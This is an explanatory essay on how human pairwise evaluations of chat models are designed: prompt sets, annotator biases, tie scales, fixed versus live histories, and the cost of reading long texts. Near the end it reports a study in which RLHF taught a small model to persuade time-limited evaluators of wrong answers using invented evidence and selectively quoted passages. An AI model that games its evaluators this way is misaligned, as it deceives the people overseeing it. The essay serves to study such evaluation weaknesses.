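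The context limit also changed the set of prompts. For the open models, Touvron and colleagues removed every prompt of more than 1,000 tokens. The ChatGPT comparison has 2,256 multi-turn prompts, while the MPT comparison has 1,293, which is 43% fewer. The Falcon comparison has 1,960 under the same limit, and Touvron and colleagues don't explain why it has more than the MPT comparison. Llama 2-Chat's win rates against different baselines therefore come from different sets of conversations, and the sets for the open models contain more short ones proportionally.

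Touvron and colleagues also checked whether length affected the comparison with ChatGPT. They plotted the win rate against the number of turns and against the total number of words in the prompt and answer, and saw no trend in either plot. This is mildly reassuring about short conversations, but the longest example had 2,432 words, or about 3,200 tokens, and Llama 2 Long accepts ten times as many tokens. The finding can't be extended to a conversation that lasts for weeks or a question about a whole book.

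### Who wrote the prompts and the chat histories

A multi-turn test needs a chat history, and some model has to write the replies in it. Suppose that model had always been ChatGPT. The users' follow-up questions would then respond to the kind of thing ChatGPT says, and ChatGPT would be continuing its own conversation while Llama 2-Chat took over a stranger's. Touvron and colleagues had annotators create the histories in four ways:

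- by talking to ChatGPT;
- by talking to Llama 2-Chat;
- by getting a reply from both models at every turn and continuing with the better one;
- by switching between the two models from turn to turn.

This is a sensible design for comparing these two models, although Touvron and colleagues don't report how many histories came from each method or whether the win rate differed between them. The design is less fair to the other baselines, PaLM, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. They wrote none of the replies in the histories, so in those comparisons only Llama 2-Chat sometimes continued its own conversation.

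The subject of the prompts matters at least as much. Meta's fell into five categories: factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and dialogue. ChatGPT did better on language assistance and Llama 2-Chat on factual questions, so a different mix would have given a different winner. Touvron and colleagues warn that they included no coding or reasoning prompts. (One of their sample prompts, about removing 35% of the jelly beans from a jar, does carry the label "Reasoning", so the exclusion may not have been complete.)

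Leaving out coding probably helped Llama 2-Chat. On HumanEval, an automatic test of programming, the largest Llama 2 base model scored 29.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1. Similarly, Cohere could have reported a near draw between Command A and GPT-4.5 Preview if it had used only general prompts, on which Command A scored 47.2%. Command A scored 38.3% on code and 30.7% on reasoning.

Cohere's annotators wrote most of its roughly 800 prompts from scratch so that no competitor could have seen them in training. But the way Cohere chose the prompts may have favored its own model, Command A. Cohere wanted complex prompts and measured complexity by the number of separate demands, so a request for a summary of a certain length counts as two. It then filtered the prompts with one of its own earlier models. Cohere later found that annotators particularly liked how well Command A followed requests for a given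 format or style, and a prompt set full of such requests would give a model with that strength an advantage. People do make such requests, so the win rate is still informative, but as a result about demanding instructions.

Even the phrasing of a request can affect the comparison. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote programming problems to suit different kinds of user, such as a beginner or an AI researcher. The rewriting reversed or substantially shifted the preference between GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. Model judges cast most of the votes, so it is unclear whether people's preferences would shift as much.

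### What the annotator sees

Annotators may favour a company they admire, so researchers hide the models' names. Touvron and colleagues called them Model A and Model B, but the style of a reply can still reveal which model wrote it. When someone asked for a haircut that suits everybody, ChatGPT's reply began "As an AI language model", while the reply from a smaller Llama 2-Chat model described the model as "a helpful and respectful assistant", almost word for word from its system prompt. An annotator who had read fifty such pairs could probably tell which was which. Researchers could check by asking annotators to guess, which would take very little extra work.

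The position of an answer on the screen also affects votes, a finding that Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues trace back to 1969 in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions when humans compared model answers, and gives annotators' sensitivity to order as one possible cause. Earlier research found differences of 25% to 75% for model judges.

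A difference of 5.1% is small, but so are many leads that companies report. If order caused all of it, a study that always put its own model in the better position would turn a draw into a win of about 52.5% to 47.5%. Touvron and colleagues and Cohere both randomised the order. The annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) explain that the labels A and B change independently from one example to the next, so that nobody tries to work out which model is A. Randomising shares the benefit of the better position between the two models, but annotators can still favour a position, and votes that depend only on position pull the result towards a draw.

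Those guidelines also told annotators to ignore Markdown symbols, such as the asterisks that chat models often use to mark bold text and lists. A chat website turns these symbols into formatting, but the annotators saw them raw in a spreadsheet, so an answer with many headings and lists that would look tidy on a website looked cluttered. Telling people to ignore the clutter may not be enough, because style affects votes even on questions of fact.

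Touvron and colleagues found that on some factual questions both models answered correctly, and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer because of its style. They warn that its lead on factual questions does not measure how often either model makes things up. Researchers who later ranked many models try to remove the effect of style statistically, but a study with one baseline can at least show annotators both answers as users would see them.

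### The answer scale

Researchers can force annotators to choose A or B, let them record a tie, or offer several degrees of preference. This choice can greatly affect the win rate. In Meta's evaluation, Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. If annotators had been forced to choose, its win rate could have been anywhere from 36% to 67.5%, or about 52% if the ties had split evenly.

Forced choice produces a vote from every comparison, but some votes may be close to guesses. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. When Meta collected preferences to train Llama 2-Chat, the share of pairs where annotators were unsure or saw a negligible difference grew as the model got better.

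Allowing ties creates a new difficulty, because people disagree about how small a difference must be to count as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. Instructions can also raise or lower the number of ties. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) told annotators to use the tie option sparingly, then excluded ties from the win rate and reported them separately.

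A scale with several degrees of preference records how much better one response is, but researchers usually discard this detail when they count wins. If model A is slightly better on 60 of 100 prompts and model B is much better on the other 40, model A wins 60% of the comparisons, although most users would probably prefer model B. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) addresses this with a second count that includes only strong preferences. In the example, model B would win that count 40 to 0.

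There is some evidence that strong preferences are also more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The numbers are too small to be sure of the difference, but "slightly better" judgments are weak support for a win if participants repeat their choice little more than half the time.

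Cohere used five labels and counted slight and strong preferences alike. It found that scoring the degrees separately did not change the ranking of the models, but kept the finer scale because it helped annotators feel confident in their ratings. Any study that collects degrees of preference can run the same check. The full seven-way counts for Llama 2-Chat would show whether the wins in its 36% were mostly clear or slight.

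### What recent reports disclose

Companies still publish human side-by-side tests, but newer reports are not always more detailed. The table compares how Meta, Cohere and DeepSeek describe their tests. DeepSeek's compares its model with Claude Opus 4.6 on Chinese office work, such as analysing information and drafting documents.

| | *Llama 2* (2023) | *Command A* (2025) | *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) |
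| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts or tasks | 4,173 against ChatGPT | About 800 | 30 |
| Baseline's system prompt | Printed in full | Not given | Not given |
| Temperature | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Random order | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Annotators | Three per pair | About 65 per run | Not stated |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | No |

Cohere discloses where its prompts came from, how it counted ties and which companies' services supplied most of the baseline answers. But it reports no confidence intervals, so a reader may take its 50.4% against GPT-4o on general prompts for a narrow win. With 350 prompts, the margin of error could be as much as five points either way.

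DeepSeek's result needs more caution. Annotators judged the work on task completion, instruction following, content quality and formatting, without knowing which model was which. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max had a "non-loss rate" of 63%. This rate counts ties as well as wins, so it favours whichever model it is calculated for. Two equally good models that tied on 26% of tasks would both have a non-loss rate of 63%. If each task counted once, 63% is 19 out of 30 tasks, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

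Both models also ran in DeepSeek's own agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it. A harness can improve or worsen a model's performance, much as a system prompt can, and DeepSeek does not report running Claude again in a harness that Anthropic recommends.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for this kind of disclosure written for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers who use human graders to state at least the graders' qualifications and institutional affiliation. For full compliance, developers should also give the number of graders and how they recruited them, and the standard asks for some indication of how far the graders agreed. In their accounts of their tests, Cohere gives the number of annotators but DeepSeek does not, and neither company reports how often the annotators agreed.

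## Judging a turn, a final reply or a whole conversation

Researchers who test models on conversations also have to decide how much of a conversation an annotator judges at once. Four units of comparison are common:

- The annotator reads a fixed chat history and compares the replies the two models would give next.
- The annotator chats live, sees a reply from each model at every turn, and picks the one with which the chat continues.
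- The annotator reads two finished conversations side by side, one with each model, and picks the better model.
- The annotator talks with both models and then gives a verdict.

The winning model can depend on whether people judge a turn, a final reply or a whole conversation. Xiong and colleagues used fixed conversation histories to evaluate Llama 2 Long, as Meta had for Llama 2-Chat, while Bai and colleagues collected votes turn by turn in live chats.

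### One dinner, four verdicts

Suppose a user is planning a dinner and mentions in the first message that one guest has a nut allergy. Over the next four messages, the user asks for a starter, a main course, a dessert and a wine, and in the sixth, a shopping list. Model A's replies are lively and full of ideas, while model B's are plain. But A suggests an almond cake for dessert and includes ground almonds in its shopping list, whereas B suggests a lemon tart and keeps nuts off its list. A gives the better reply at four of the six turns, but following its advice could put the guest in hospital.

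| Unit | What the annotator sees | Likely winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next reply to a fixed history | Two shopping lists for a nut-free menu that neither model planned | A |
| Choice at every turn | An almond cake at turn 4, then no further trace of it | A, by five turns to one |
| Two finished conversations | The allergy at the top of A's conversation and the almonds at the bottom | B, if the annotator connects the two |
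| Verdict after talking with both | The same mistake, in a conversation of the annotator's own | B, if the annotator cares about the allergy |

In the live chat, the annotator notices the almonds at turn 4 and picks the lemon tart. The chat continues with the tart, so at turn 6 A writes a lively shopping list for a menu that no longer contains its mistake, and wins that turn too. A is the worse model, but because the annotator's choice removed its mistake from the chat, A loses only one vote in six for an error that would have ruined the whole dinner.

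Researchers could catch the mistake with a fixed history that ended just before the dessert, but they would have to know in advance where to end it.

### The fixed-history problem

When a model answers from a fixed history, the earlier replies are not its own, so the evaluation misses any mistakes it would have made in those turns. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions during a conversation, warns that correct earlier replies can also inflate scores on later turns by giving the model examples to copy.

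*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's success on the last reply depends on which model had the earlier conversation. A language model played the user, and a program used fixed rules to pass or fail the tested model's last reply. The researchers chose scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation. When the failing model continued from the passing model's conversation and wrote only the last reply, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When the passing model continued from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4% of cases. No verdict changed when a model continued from a conversation of its own.

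Almost none of this showed in the average scores. On 200 matched cases, models passed 32.5% of the time with fixed histories and 36.5% in live conversations, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have thought using fixed histories was harmless. In a pairwise comparison, two models that share a history also tend to share the success or failure it leads to, which presumably pulls the win rate towards 50%. Chen and colleagues designed their scenarios as stress tests and used no human judges for these verdicts, so the effect in everyday chats may well be smaller.

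Many of the failures came from the conversation rather than the difficulty of the task. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows request by request into a business system with barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasts. The user then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The tested model identified the project's increased complexity but wrote the plan anyway. When Chen and colleagues put all of a user's facts and requests into a single prompt, models got a substantial share of the failed scenarios right.

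An older study, *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), had crowdworkers hold 1,446 live conversations with four question-answering systems that are primitive by today's standards. On fixed conversation histories with correct earlier answers, GraphFlow scored 64.9 for word overlap and a simpler system based on the language model BERT scored 63.2. The order reversed in the live conversations, where the BERT system answered 82.6% of questions correctly and GraphFlow answered 81.0%.

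Both gaps are small, so the reversal alone would not prove much. When the researchers replaced the correct answers in the history with each system's own answers, BERT's score fell by 8.6 points and GraphFlow's by 15.3. This difference is stronger evidence, because it shows that GraphFlow's lead had depended on correct answers it would not have given itself.

If the history contains a model's own replies, the user's prepared messages may no longer fit. Li, Gao and colleagues found that 23% of the questions became invalid. In one conversation, the user asked for a band's first song and then asked, "How did it fare?" The system had failed to name a song, so "it" referred to nothing.

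#### When the history matters less

One recent result seems to point the other way. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge a model's reply at the end of a conversation against the same model's reply to the same request without the preceding conversation. The conversations had up to eight user messages, and GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies. A win rate of 50% would mean the conversation made no difference.

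Nine of the ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5.2 (47.6%), GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B (34.0%). Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2%. So most models seem to write worse replies late in a conversation than to a fresh request. Some of the gap may reflect length, which Graf and colleagues adjusted for in their comparison with GPT-4 but not in this one. If models write shorter replies later in a conversation, a judge biased toward long answers will score them lower.

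Graf and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's earlier replies with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of Olmo 3 7B. No score changed by more than two points, a much smaller effect than the one in *TurnFlow*.

The final request probably explains the difference. In *TURNWISE*, every request makes sense without the conversation, so a model can answer well while ignoring the earlier turns. The test can show that a history distracts a model, but not that the model has forgotten something. In the dinner example, the shopping list depends entirely on the earlier turns, so who wrote them should matter a great deal.

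#### Where to stop the history

Fixed histories remain popular because both models get the same input and annotators can work quickly. For *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, 16 models and a group of people each wrote the next part of 300 conversations, and annotators made 42,000 pairwise comparisons. Collecting that many judgements from live conversations would take far longer.

The result can depend heavily on the turn at which the conversation history stops. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a person's reply and a model's at each of 23 turns. Only 5% preferred the model's reply at turn 12, compared with 68% at turn 19, so testing only turn 19 would have shown a preference for the model. There was no significant trend over the conversation.

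Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, dealt with this by testing models at every point of 800 conversations, most of them written by professional scriptwriters. They asked annotators whether the model's reply was reasonable, rather than which of two replies was more reasonable, because people in their pilot study struggled to rank two replies that both made sense. The annotators read only about 560 characters of history on average, so we can learn little from the study about long conversations.

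An annotator who judges one reply also can't see what it leads to. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), two annotators ranked pairs of replies that the researchers had already ranked by simulating the rest of the conversation. Where the rankings differed, the annotators had often recorded a tie. The researchers suggest that the annotators could not foresee how the conversation would develop. For example, a question that gets a distressed person talking may look no better than a kind remark until the person replies.

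### Two finished conversations side by side

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) presents a method for comparing whole conversations. The annotator reads two finished chats, each between a model and a person, with the models' messages in colour and the people's in grey. The annotator must then choose one of the two models, and ties are not allowed. Comparing whole conversations exposes faults that no single reply can show, such as a model repeating itself.

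The researchers tried 13 wordings of the question and kept those on which annotators agreed most:

| Question | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| If one speaker is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? (rejected) | 69.6% |

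Later studies, including the one by Smith and colleagues, reused these questions almost word for word. The evidence for the questions is limited, because Li, Weston and Roller tested each wording with about 20 annotations of a single pair of conversations, which compared a person with a weak model. With so few annotations, even the difference between 86.7% and 69.6% could be due to chance.

Their checks on crowdworkers are easier to recommend. Each worker's first task compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak model, and the researchers discarded all the votes of anyone who preferred the model. They also excluded workers who never gave a reason for a choice, and let each worker judge only a few pairs. A check like the first is easy to build into a pairwise test because the right answer is known, whereas nobody knows the right score out of five for a conversation.

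In one set of tests, the method found significant differences in eight of ten pairings, compared with six for ratings on a scale. It also lets researchers reuse old conversations when a new model comes out, so they don't have to run the old models again.

To save more time, Li, Weston and Roller also had each model talk to itself and showed annotators these self-chats. Six of the seven models ranked in the same order as they had in conversations with people. The seventh, from Hugging Face, quickly became unnatural when it talked to itself. Against a simple baseline called KVMemNN, it won 55% of comparisons based on chats with people but only 26% of those based on self-chats. Self-chats are a reasonable early check, but a model can lose because of a fault that appears only when it talks to itself.

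An annotator with two finished conversations could catch the almonds in the dinner example, but only if the question calls for it. Many people might sensibly choose A if asked which model they would rather talk to for a long time. Annotators in *PADMÉ* (2026) compare two conversations on one named criterion and are told that a conversation can fail the task and still win. Researchers who want to know whether the model did the job have to ask that separately.

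Shortening conversations can also remove evidence that raters need. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared pairs of tutoring conversations, some of which had originally run to 60 turns. The researchers cut them all to five turns, citing the limits of working memory. But raters can reread a conversation on a screen instead of holding it all in mind. After the cut, they would miss a tutor contradicting itself at turn 20.

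### Which method separated which models

Smith and colleagues compared these methods directly. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a chat model that Facebook released in 2020, against three others: the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens, a much smaller BlenderBot, and a model of the same size with no training on dialogue datasets. All four models are obsolete, but the study is still among the best evidence on how the choice of method affects a result.

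In the live chats, crowdworkers chose between two replies at each of six turns. Others compared two finished conversations, as in *ACUTE-EVAL*. A third group talked with only one model, marked each reply as good or not, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers turned these marks and ratings into win rates by drawing scores at random from two models and counting how often one model's score was higher. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate on the question of which model people preferred.

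| Opponent | Choice at every turn | Two finished conversations | One model, marks at every turn | One model, rating at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The last row shows the clearest difference. When the question was which model sounded more human, BlenderBot won 93% of the live chats but only 54% of the comparisons between finished conversations. Its opponent, which had no dialogue training, often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suspect that people easily notice this during a chat but can easily miss it when reading the chat afterwards.

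When BlenderBot was compared with the opponent that had no minimum length, both pairwise methods gave it a much bigger lead than the ratings did. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better, so they treat a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. But the two models differed only in how much they wrote, and seeing long and short replies side by side makes that difference obvious. Annotators' preference for long replies may simply have had more influence on the pairwise results.

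The results against the smaller model are too close to rank the methods. The live chats averaged about 40 conversations per comparison, so the margin of error is roughly 16 points either way.

#### Turning six votes into one result

Choosing a winner at every turn produces several votes per conversation, and Smith and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. If a model wins *x* turns and its opponent wins *y*, the linear win rate is *x*/(*x* + *y*). The squared win rate is *x*²/(*x*² + *y*²), calculated for each conversation and then averaged. Winner-takes-all counts the whole conversation as a win for the model that wins more turns.

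| Opponent (turns 2 to 6) | Linear | Squared | Winner-takes-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum length | 67% | 72% | 74% |
| Smaller model | 52% | 53% | 49% |
| No dialogue training | 82% | 88% | 93% |

The same votes against the model without dialogue training can give a win rate of 82% or 93%, depending on the scoring rule. Squaring and winner-takes-all enlarge a clear lead but add no information. Winner-takes-all also made results less stable. When the researchers split the votes against the smaller model into 45-minute blocks of work, the win rate typically varied by 8 points between blocks under linear scoring and by 24 under winner-takes-all.

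In the dinner example, A wins five turns to one. That gives A 83% under linear scoring, 96% under squared scoring and 100% under winner-takes-all, which discards the only vote that recorded the dangerous mistake.

Leaving out the first turn can also change which model wins. BlenderBot won only 26% of first turns against the smaller model, possibly because it was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello". Its linear win rate was 48% over all six turns but 52% without the first. Smith and colleagues report both figures, but a company evaluating its own model could publish only the favorable one.

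#### What each method cost

The two pairwise methods took similar amounts of crowdworkers' time. Comparing two models on one question took 5.7 hours when workers chose at every turn and 6.0 hours when they chose between finished conversations. Having workers talk with a single model and rate it took 4.4 hours per model, but covered all three questions the researchers asked. Evaluating two models on all three questions would therefore take about 9 hours with ratings and 17 or 18 with pairwise choices. Ratings save less time when researchers have to rate old models again alongside a new one.

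Smith and colleagues also tried mixing votes from live turns with votes on finished conversations, in a ratio of one to five. The mixture worked tolerably in most cases but did not beat the best single method. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) keeps the two kinds of judgement separate. Five annotators with a background in counselling compared single replies and also judged complete conversations, which can show whether a model that wins most turns still loses the conversation.

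### A verdict after talking with both models

Participants in Petrova and colleagues' study talked with two models before comparing them, which comes closest to how ordinary users choose a product. Each model's earlier mistakes stay in its conversation, and the person can ask about anything that seems wrong. Someone who really has a guest with an allergy will probably check the shopping list, but a crowdworker playing that role may not.

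The drawback is that each person has a different conversation. If one model gets an easy question and the other a hard one, the verdict depends partly on luck, and only a large number of participants evens this out. People may also give the end of a chat too much weight. Smith and colleagues compared marks for single replies with the rating at the end, and found that marks for later replies predicted that rating better than marks for early ones. Even in a six-turn chat, a good last reply might make people overlook a bad third one.

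A verdict also covers only the turns that took place. *UserSWE* (2026), an automatically scored test of coding agents in conversation, shows that the number of turns can change how current models rank. GPT-6-Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn but had solved the most tasks by the eighth. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn but finished behind Claude Opus 5 on the main measure. The four agents' final scores were close, within six points of each other. But Petrova and colleagues required only three turns, and a participant who stopped there could have missed the later turns, where an agent like GPT-6-Astra does best.

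### Conversations that take 20 minutes to read

All these methods become expensive when the conversation is long. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that stores facts from earlier chats and looks them up when it replies. Annotators read four earlier sessions between the same two speakers, then chose between two replies for the fifth. They judged which reply better fitted the user's established character and was more fluent, engaging and coherent. They could not record a tie.

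The three annotators, all graduate-level researchers in language processing, compared G-Long with three baselines on 50 examples each. The examples averaged 51 turns and took 15 to 20 minutes each to judge, so one person would need 37 to 50 hours to judge all 150. G-Long won 64% of comparisons with LD-Agent and 52% with MemoryBank, both rival memory systems, and 54% with a model that received the whole history. The combined result fell just short of statistical significance.

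Choi and colleagues defend the small sample by arguing that annotators can't judge long-term consistency from snippets. They are right, and few studies of long conversations make their annotators read so much. But the test still uses a fixed history. None of the systems took part in the first four sessions, so the annotators could see whether a system used a fact from session 2, but not whether it would have asked the question that brought out that fact.

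Some conversations are too long for annotators to read in full. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), two annotators checked the quality of such conversations, which were artificial, by reading the first 25 turns to learn the subject and then looking at different parts of the rest. This may be enough to judge whether a conversation flows naturally, but it would be a poor way to compare two models' memories. If a user mentions a nut allergy in a turn the annotator skips, the annotator has no reason to object when a model later suggests almonds. Researchers who know where the important instruction is can show it to the annotator next to the final replies, but this only tests the instructions they thought to look for.

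## Tasks in which the answer depends on a long text

A long prompt doesn't test whether a model can use a long text if the answer is in a single paragraph. Suppose a user gives a model a 100,000-token novel and asks who inherits the house. If the last paragraph names the heir, a model that read only the final page would do as well as one that read the whole book. Asking whether the nephew knew about the second will when he sold the boat does test long-text use, because the model has to combine the date of the will in chapter 3, the sale in chapter 11 and a letter in chapter 27.

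Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, distinguish long-context tasks by scope, which is how much necessary information there is to find, and dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find in the text. They concluded that most long-context tests of the time were demanding in only one of these respects. They classified the tests by judgement because they had no way to measure either property.

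Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) quantified both terms in *Beyond Context Length*. Scope is the share of the context that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If two 300-token passages answer a question about the novel, the scope is 0.6%. The dispersion is 80% if about 80,000 tokens separate the passages, and 1% if 1,000 tokens do. A third measure, reasoning depth, counts the steps that must happen in sequence. Looking up the release years of two films and comparing them has a depth of two, because neither look-up depends on the other.

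The researchers measured these properties for 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and ran four current models on them. The table gives the estimated change in score, in percentage points, from a question at the 25th percentile of its task to one at the 75th.

| Property | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | −2.1 |
| Context length | −1.7 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 |
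| Dispersion | −1.1 |

Scores were 2.0 points lower on longer inputs when the evidence was widely dispersed and 1.1 points lower when it was not. Qin and colleagues call the first drop sharp, which overstates a two-point difference. These results are correlations, and one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored higher when the scope was wider. Still, a study that reports only the length of its inputs omits properties that matter about as much.

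For the median question, the evidence made up 0.66% of the context. An annotator judging the answers may therefore need to read very little of the text, if someone can identify the relevant part.

### Writing questions that need the text

The evidence needed to answer the questions should lie at different depths in the text. In *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a guide for practitioners, Yan recommends asking about the beginning, middle and end of a document. He describes NovelQA, a test on 89 English novels, in which models did worse when the evidence lay beyond the first 100,000 tokens. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) covers all depths by having GPT-4o write 814 queries from pieces of about 4,000 tokens throughout 16 novels. But a query written from one piece may well be answerable from that piece alone.

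Some questions should require several passages of the text, as 35% of those in NovelQA do. The popular "needle in a haystack" test requires the model to find only one conspicuous sentence. *LongAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models on long instructions, used a version that hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park at ten different depths in a collection of essays, then asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Hugging Face reports that results on such simple tests do not predict how well models summarise or answer with citations.

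Other questions should have no answer in the text. Yan's example is a question about the penalty for trademark infringement when the document is a residential lease. A good model replies that the lease doesn't cover this instead of inventing a clause. The opposite error, claiming that the text lacks something it contains, shows up only on answerable questions, so a test needs both kinds. In a pairwise comparison, the invented clause can easily look like the more helpful answer. Annotators can't confirm that the answer is missing without going through the whole document, so the person who wrote the question has to tell them.

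Researchers should also run the models without the text, because a model may have been trained on a famous novel or may guess the answer. Qin and colleagues dropped every question that a screening model answered correctly with no context, and *LongAlign* avoided popular texts for the same reason.

A second control keeps only part of the text. Xiong and colleagues report a similar comparison in an appendix. On NarrativeQA, which asks about novels and film scripts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Long scored 25.6 for word overlap with prompts of up to 16,000 tokens and 27.4 with up to 32,000. Either the added text seldom held the answer or the model made little use of it. The scores alone don't show which, but researchers who have recorded where the evidence lies can tell.

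A human study could use the same control by having annotators compare a model's answer when given the whole novel with its answer when given only the final page. If informed readers see no difference between the two answers to the question about the heir, that question doesn't belong in a long-context test.

### What it costs to read

The following figures are illustrations, not times that any study reported. They assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

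| Length in tokens | Words | Time for one reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 12,300 | 51 minutes |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 5 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 52 hours |

If each of the 2,352 examples in the Llama 2 Long study had been 16,384 tokens long, and all three annotators had read each text once, the reading alone would have taken about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. At 18 dollars an hour, the rate in *Gavel* (2026), a study of legal summaries, it would have cost about $108,000. The inputs may have been much shorter, or the annotators may have skimmed. Xiong and colleagues remark that long-context judgements need skilled annotators, but those annotators also need enough time to read the texts.

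The easiest way to save time is to ask several questions about each text. Asking ten per text cuts the 6,000 hours to 600. But ten questions about one novel are weaker evidence than one question about each of ten novels, because a model that happens to handle that one novel badly may lose on all ten questions.

### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge answers about a text they have no time to read. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's votes. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students.

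Each evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if not. The passage would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so they could read roughly a fifth of it. The right answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

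Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model in two ways, once on human judgements of arguments about such passages and once on votes from Chatbot Arena. The evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

| Training data | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | All decisions that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
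| Judgements of arguments | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy on the questions, but evaluators approved its answers more often, by 6.0 points after the first kind of training and 9.4 after the second. They were wrong in 58.5% of their decisions, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes for both versions, so the errors were not due to a lack of effort. The error rate rose for over 70% of evaluators.

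The trained model made its wrong answers more convincing. Both versions invented evidence, but the untrained one sometimes wrote nonsense or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained one stayed consistent and backed its answers with plausible figures or selected quotations. An evaluator can expose an invented quotation by searching the passage, but it is much harder to notice in three minutes that a real quotation is misleading without the paragraph that follows it.

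The result is limited because the model was small and is now obsolete, Wen and colleagues deliberately restricted evaluators to three minutes, and the evaluators judged one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison, a disagreement between the answers might lead evaluators to the disputed passage, or they might choose the more persuasive answer. But an annotator who gets half an hour for a 100,000-token novel can read about a tenth of it, a smaller share than Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read of their texts.

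### Ways to save reading, and what each risks

#### Annotators who already know the text

For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues avoided paying annotators to read whole novels by hiring 14 freelancers on Upwork who between them had already read 26 novels for pleasure. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. With the full book at hand, the annotators marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence.

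| Model | Faithful claims | Text the model summarised at a time (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 180,000 |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 100,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 2,048 |
| Mixtral | 69% | 2,048 |

The method is more useful than the ranking, because the models are now outdated and the comparison was not entirely fair. Claude could process many of the books whole, while GPT-4 worked from pieces of about 1,500 words and then merged the results. The evaluation cost $5,200 in total, and the work on each book took about 11 hours, not counting the time annotators had already spent reading it.

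Claims about a book can be hard to verify even for annotators who know it. One annotator could tell at once whether a claim about the novel's themes was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it, and another noted that the right citation for a claim about style would be the whole book. Readers can also misremember, and people who choose a book for pleasure may not resemble those who have to summarise it for work. Such readers are also scarce. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) limited its human check to one book, citing the cost of having several people read long documents.

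#### Judging claim by claim

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested whether people agree more when judging small pieces of an answer than when judging the whole. They had surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% did no human evaluation of the summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 asked annotators to judge the whole summary, and only 12 reported agreement between annotators.

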